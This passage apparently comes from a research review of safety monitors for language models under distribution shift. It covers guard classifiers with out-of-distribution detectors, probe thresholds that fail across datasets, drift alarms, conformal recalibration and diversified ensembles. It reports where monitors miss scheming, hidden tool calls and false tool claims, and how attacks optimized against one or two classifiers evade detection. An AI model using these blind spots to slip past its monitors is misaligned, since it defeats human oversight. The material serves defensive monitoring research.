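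$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe ones. Neither choice used examples of the seven new failures. When they used both detectors, $S_{\text{OOD}}$ was the average of the two normalized scores. The table gives recall for a guard based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

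| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
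| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new types | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight rows, which rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. Jailbreaks account for over 40% of the gain on the new types, and every combination caught less than a tenth of the cases involving tools or insecure code. Perplexity did badly on tool deception because only a few tokens in these conversations are unusual, and averaging dilutes them. Averaging caused the same problem for Google's linear probe on long prompts.

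An ensemble of five guards that used the highest suspicion score from any member averaged 37.1%, slightly below a single guard, because the members' outputs were highly correlated. Adding detectors helped small guards more reliably than large ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard with both detectors averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard without detectors. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma guard, both detectors added only 0.4 points, although the Mahalanobis detector alone added 2.6.

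### Harmless text that looks new

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure how often flagging unfamiliar text causes false alarms. The guard alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with the perplexity detector and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector, at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector cut this to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. This fix needs little data, but developers can only make it after they have noticed the new domain and checked that the examples are harmless. It may also make harmful Swahili conversations look familiar to the detector, so that only the guard could catch them. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't show whether the guard would. A false positive rate of zero on Swahili wouldn't show this either, because a guard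 that never flags anything in Swahili would have the same rate.

The detectors are also limited by which features the model has learned and by the difficulty of choosing among them. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance of its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to guessing, because the classifier had not learned the features that distinguish dogs from cats. In larger models, restricting the distance to the most useful principal components raised AUROC by over 10 points on average, but choosing those components required examples of the new data, and the best choice for one dataset made detection worse on others. Yoo and Skapars had the same problem choosing components for their deception probe.

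Li and colleagues illustrate a different problem with perplexity. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones follow a bell curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is much more likely to be new. The best detector would flag high values and ignore low ones, but a developer can't know this without knowing where the new data lie. Similarly, a rare dialect and a rare attack can both give a text high perplexity.

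### More kinds of failure in training

Developers might not need a detector if training on enough kinds of failure taught a guard to recognize new ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding the MOOD failures to the training data. They first trained seven guards, each with one failure type added, and counted how many cases of each type at least one of the other six guards caught (the "union"). Then, for each type, they trained a single guard with the other six types added ("all-but-one").

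Both set-ups benefit from similarities between failure types. For example, training on one kind of tool deception helped with the other. Only the all-but-one guard could also learn from the variety of its training data. It did much better than the union on hidden tool calls and scheming, but about the same on most other types.

The comparison may understate the value of variety because the union was allowed more false alarms. Each of its six guards could flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the all-but-one guard could flag only 1%.

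### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

A monitor may still rank texts well in a new setting but produce far more false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The training data were 450 prompts from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. An independent test set included OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

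On OR-Bench, switching from a base model to its reasoning successor changed the probes' AUROC by −0.015 to +0.042. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions on the base models, so a test on such instructions would not have revealed the false positives on OR-Bench.

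The ranking was also less accurate on a different dataset. On the base models, AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the toxic prompts in OR-Bench scored lower. A threshold set on one dataset can therefore cause missed attacks on another, as well as false alarms.

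In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for 5% false alarms on Dolly, a set of curated instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. The table shows their results for a linear probe on four models, with recall averaged over twelve jailbreak families.

| Model | AUROC | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold for 1% false alarms |
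|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.938 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.881 | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.889 | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

Setting the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts lowered the false alarm rate to between 2.8 and 5.0%, but recall fell by 20 to 36 points. The high recall with the Dolly threshold had depended on allowing more false alarms than the developers intended.

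A small change in a detector's threshold can greatly change how many attacks of one kind it catches. Another detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught 11% of a family of suffix attacks on Llama-2 at a false positive rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%. The attacks had nearly identical scores, just below the stricter threshold.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found that thresholds for a probe that detects violations of written rules also fail to transfer between domains. A threshold carried over from other domains gave false positive rates of 77 to 94%, so they recommend setting a new one in each domain. This requires harmless examples but no attacks. Unlabelled traffic can be used if the share of attacks in it is much lower than the false positive rate the operator can accept.

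### Watching for drift

A developer has to know when to reset the threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares a monitor's latest scores, for example the last 100, with a fixed set of earlier ones. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_s \left|F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s)\right|$$

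where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. The alarm goes off when $D$ exceeds a threshold set on harmless streams.

This can reveal changes that no single text would. In the example with intent and format, every combination of the two features occurs in training, so a detector that examines one text at a time finds nothing unfamiliar. But the features conflict in 26% of training texts and 74% of deployment texts. A monitor trained with ERM on both features therefore gives more scores in the middle of its range in deployment, and $D$ is 0.24. If the monitor outputs only a yes or no based on format, it flags half of the texts before and after the change, so $D$ is zero.

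Leong ran 800 tests of an alarm for detecting shifts, using four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each shifted stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 new texts, mostly harmful prompts. In 86.8% of the tests, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 scores, it went off about 40 texts after the change on average. All the failures were false alarms, which occurred on 2.0 to 9.5% of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier.

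Real drift is usually less obvious than a switch from harmless to mostly harmful prompts. In a simulation, the alarm detected 80% of the shifts only when harmful texts made up at least 20% of traffic. A method that adds up small deviations over time could detect a share of 4%, but it took about 930 texts to do so. If only one text in a thousand is an attack, neither method is likely to detect the shift.

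Varied but harmless traffic can also set off the alarm. When Leong added creative writing, code and long conversations to the harmless traffic, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

The alarm fails almost completely when an attacker targets the classifier that supplies the scores. Leong streamed 22 attacks optimized to look harmless to one classifier, and the alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing the scores of two classifiers worked better. With Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier, large score differences exposed 37 of 49 attacks that the first had scored as safe. But an attacker with access to both classifiers can optimize against both. In a test on two closely related classifiers, this succeeded for 6 of the 13 prompts that both had initially scored as unsafe.

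### Recalibrating after an alarm

Leong also tested whether a monitor could adjust without new labels after an alarm. He used conformal prediction, which gives each text a set of plausible labels instead of one. For every labelled calibration example, the method computes one minus the probability the monitor assigns to the correct label. It takes roughly the 90th percentile of these values, $q$, and includes in the set for a new text every label with a probability of at least $1-q$. If the new texts come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. The monitor abstains unless the set contains exactly one label.

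When the distribution changes, the method can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new texts. The ideal weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Leong estimated the weights with a logistic classifier that separates old texts from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. For one small classifier, paraphrasing harmful prompts reduced coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label) from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%.

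Reweighting barely helped the other three classifiers. The logistic classifier that set the weights separated old from new texts perfectly, so every calibration example got the same minimum weight and their relative importance did not change. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions made the separation imperfect and restored useful weights. Coverage on a set of real jailbreaks then rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Reweighting failed again for both models at 128 dimensions.

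A monitor can have high coverage and still be useless, because a prediction set with both labels always contains the correct one. Leong did not measure how often the monitor abstained. His calibration examples were all harmless and the new texts were all harmful, so the experiment changed the class mix as well as the inputs.

Even perfect weights can't correct a reversed shortcut, because reweighting assumes that the relation between texts and labels stays the same. In the example with intent and format, the weights would emphasize texts in which the two conflict. Format gives the correct label for 69% of those texts in training but only 3% at deployment, so the recalibrated monitor would still rely on the wrong feature.

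### Using unlabelled traffic to choose a classifier

A few labels from the new domain can correct that mistake if the developers already have a classifier that relies on the right feature. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several classifiers, or heads, on a shared network. Each head has to fit the labelled training data, but the heads have to make different predictions on unlabelled target data:

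$$\min \;\sum_i R(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \text{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the training loss, and $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which is zero when knowing one head's prediction does not help predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer relies on the same feature. The last term keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix $p(y)$. The developers then label a few target examples on which the heads disagree most and keep the most accurate head.

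Suppose format and intent both predict the label perfectly in training, and one head uses format while the other uses intent. If deployment matches the running example, the heads disagree on 74% of texts, and the intent head is right on 97% of those. Labeling one text on which they disagree would therefore identify the better head 97% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background. It reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. On tumour images from a new hospital, it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative and 68.4% for domain-adversarial training. It did much worse than Just Train Twice on the hair-colour photographs (55.0% against 81.1%) when both methods had group labels for tuning.

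The method could suit monitors because single-class datasets create the same ambiguity. But live traffic is mostly harmless, so the heads may learn to disagree about differences in style unrelated to harm. The last term also requires a guess at the share of harmful texts, and the share in the training data would be a badly wrong guess. The method also can't train the heads to disagree on an attack that has not yet appeared in the logs.

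In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) removed the need for target data by making the models disagree on the hardest training examples. They tested the method on ImageNet, a large image dataset, and trained only the last two layers of an otherwise frozen network. On a set of difficult photographs, averaging the predictions of 50 such models gave 50.6% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for an ordinary ensemble with varied hyperparameters and 37.9% for a single model. An ensemble of five models trained with Lee and colleagues' objective scored 36.3%, below the single model.

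Rubinstein and colleagues also used disagreement between the models to detect unfamiliar images, and this method beat many existing detectors. The ordinary ensemble in MOOD failed because its members were too similar, the problem this kind of training addresses. Trying the training on probes would also take little compute, since each additional linear probe needs only one more vector of weights.
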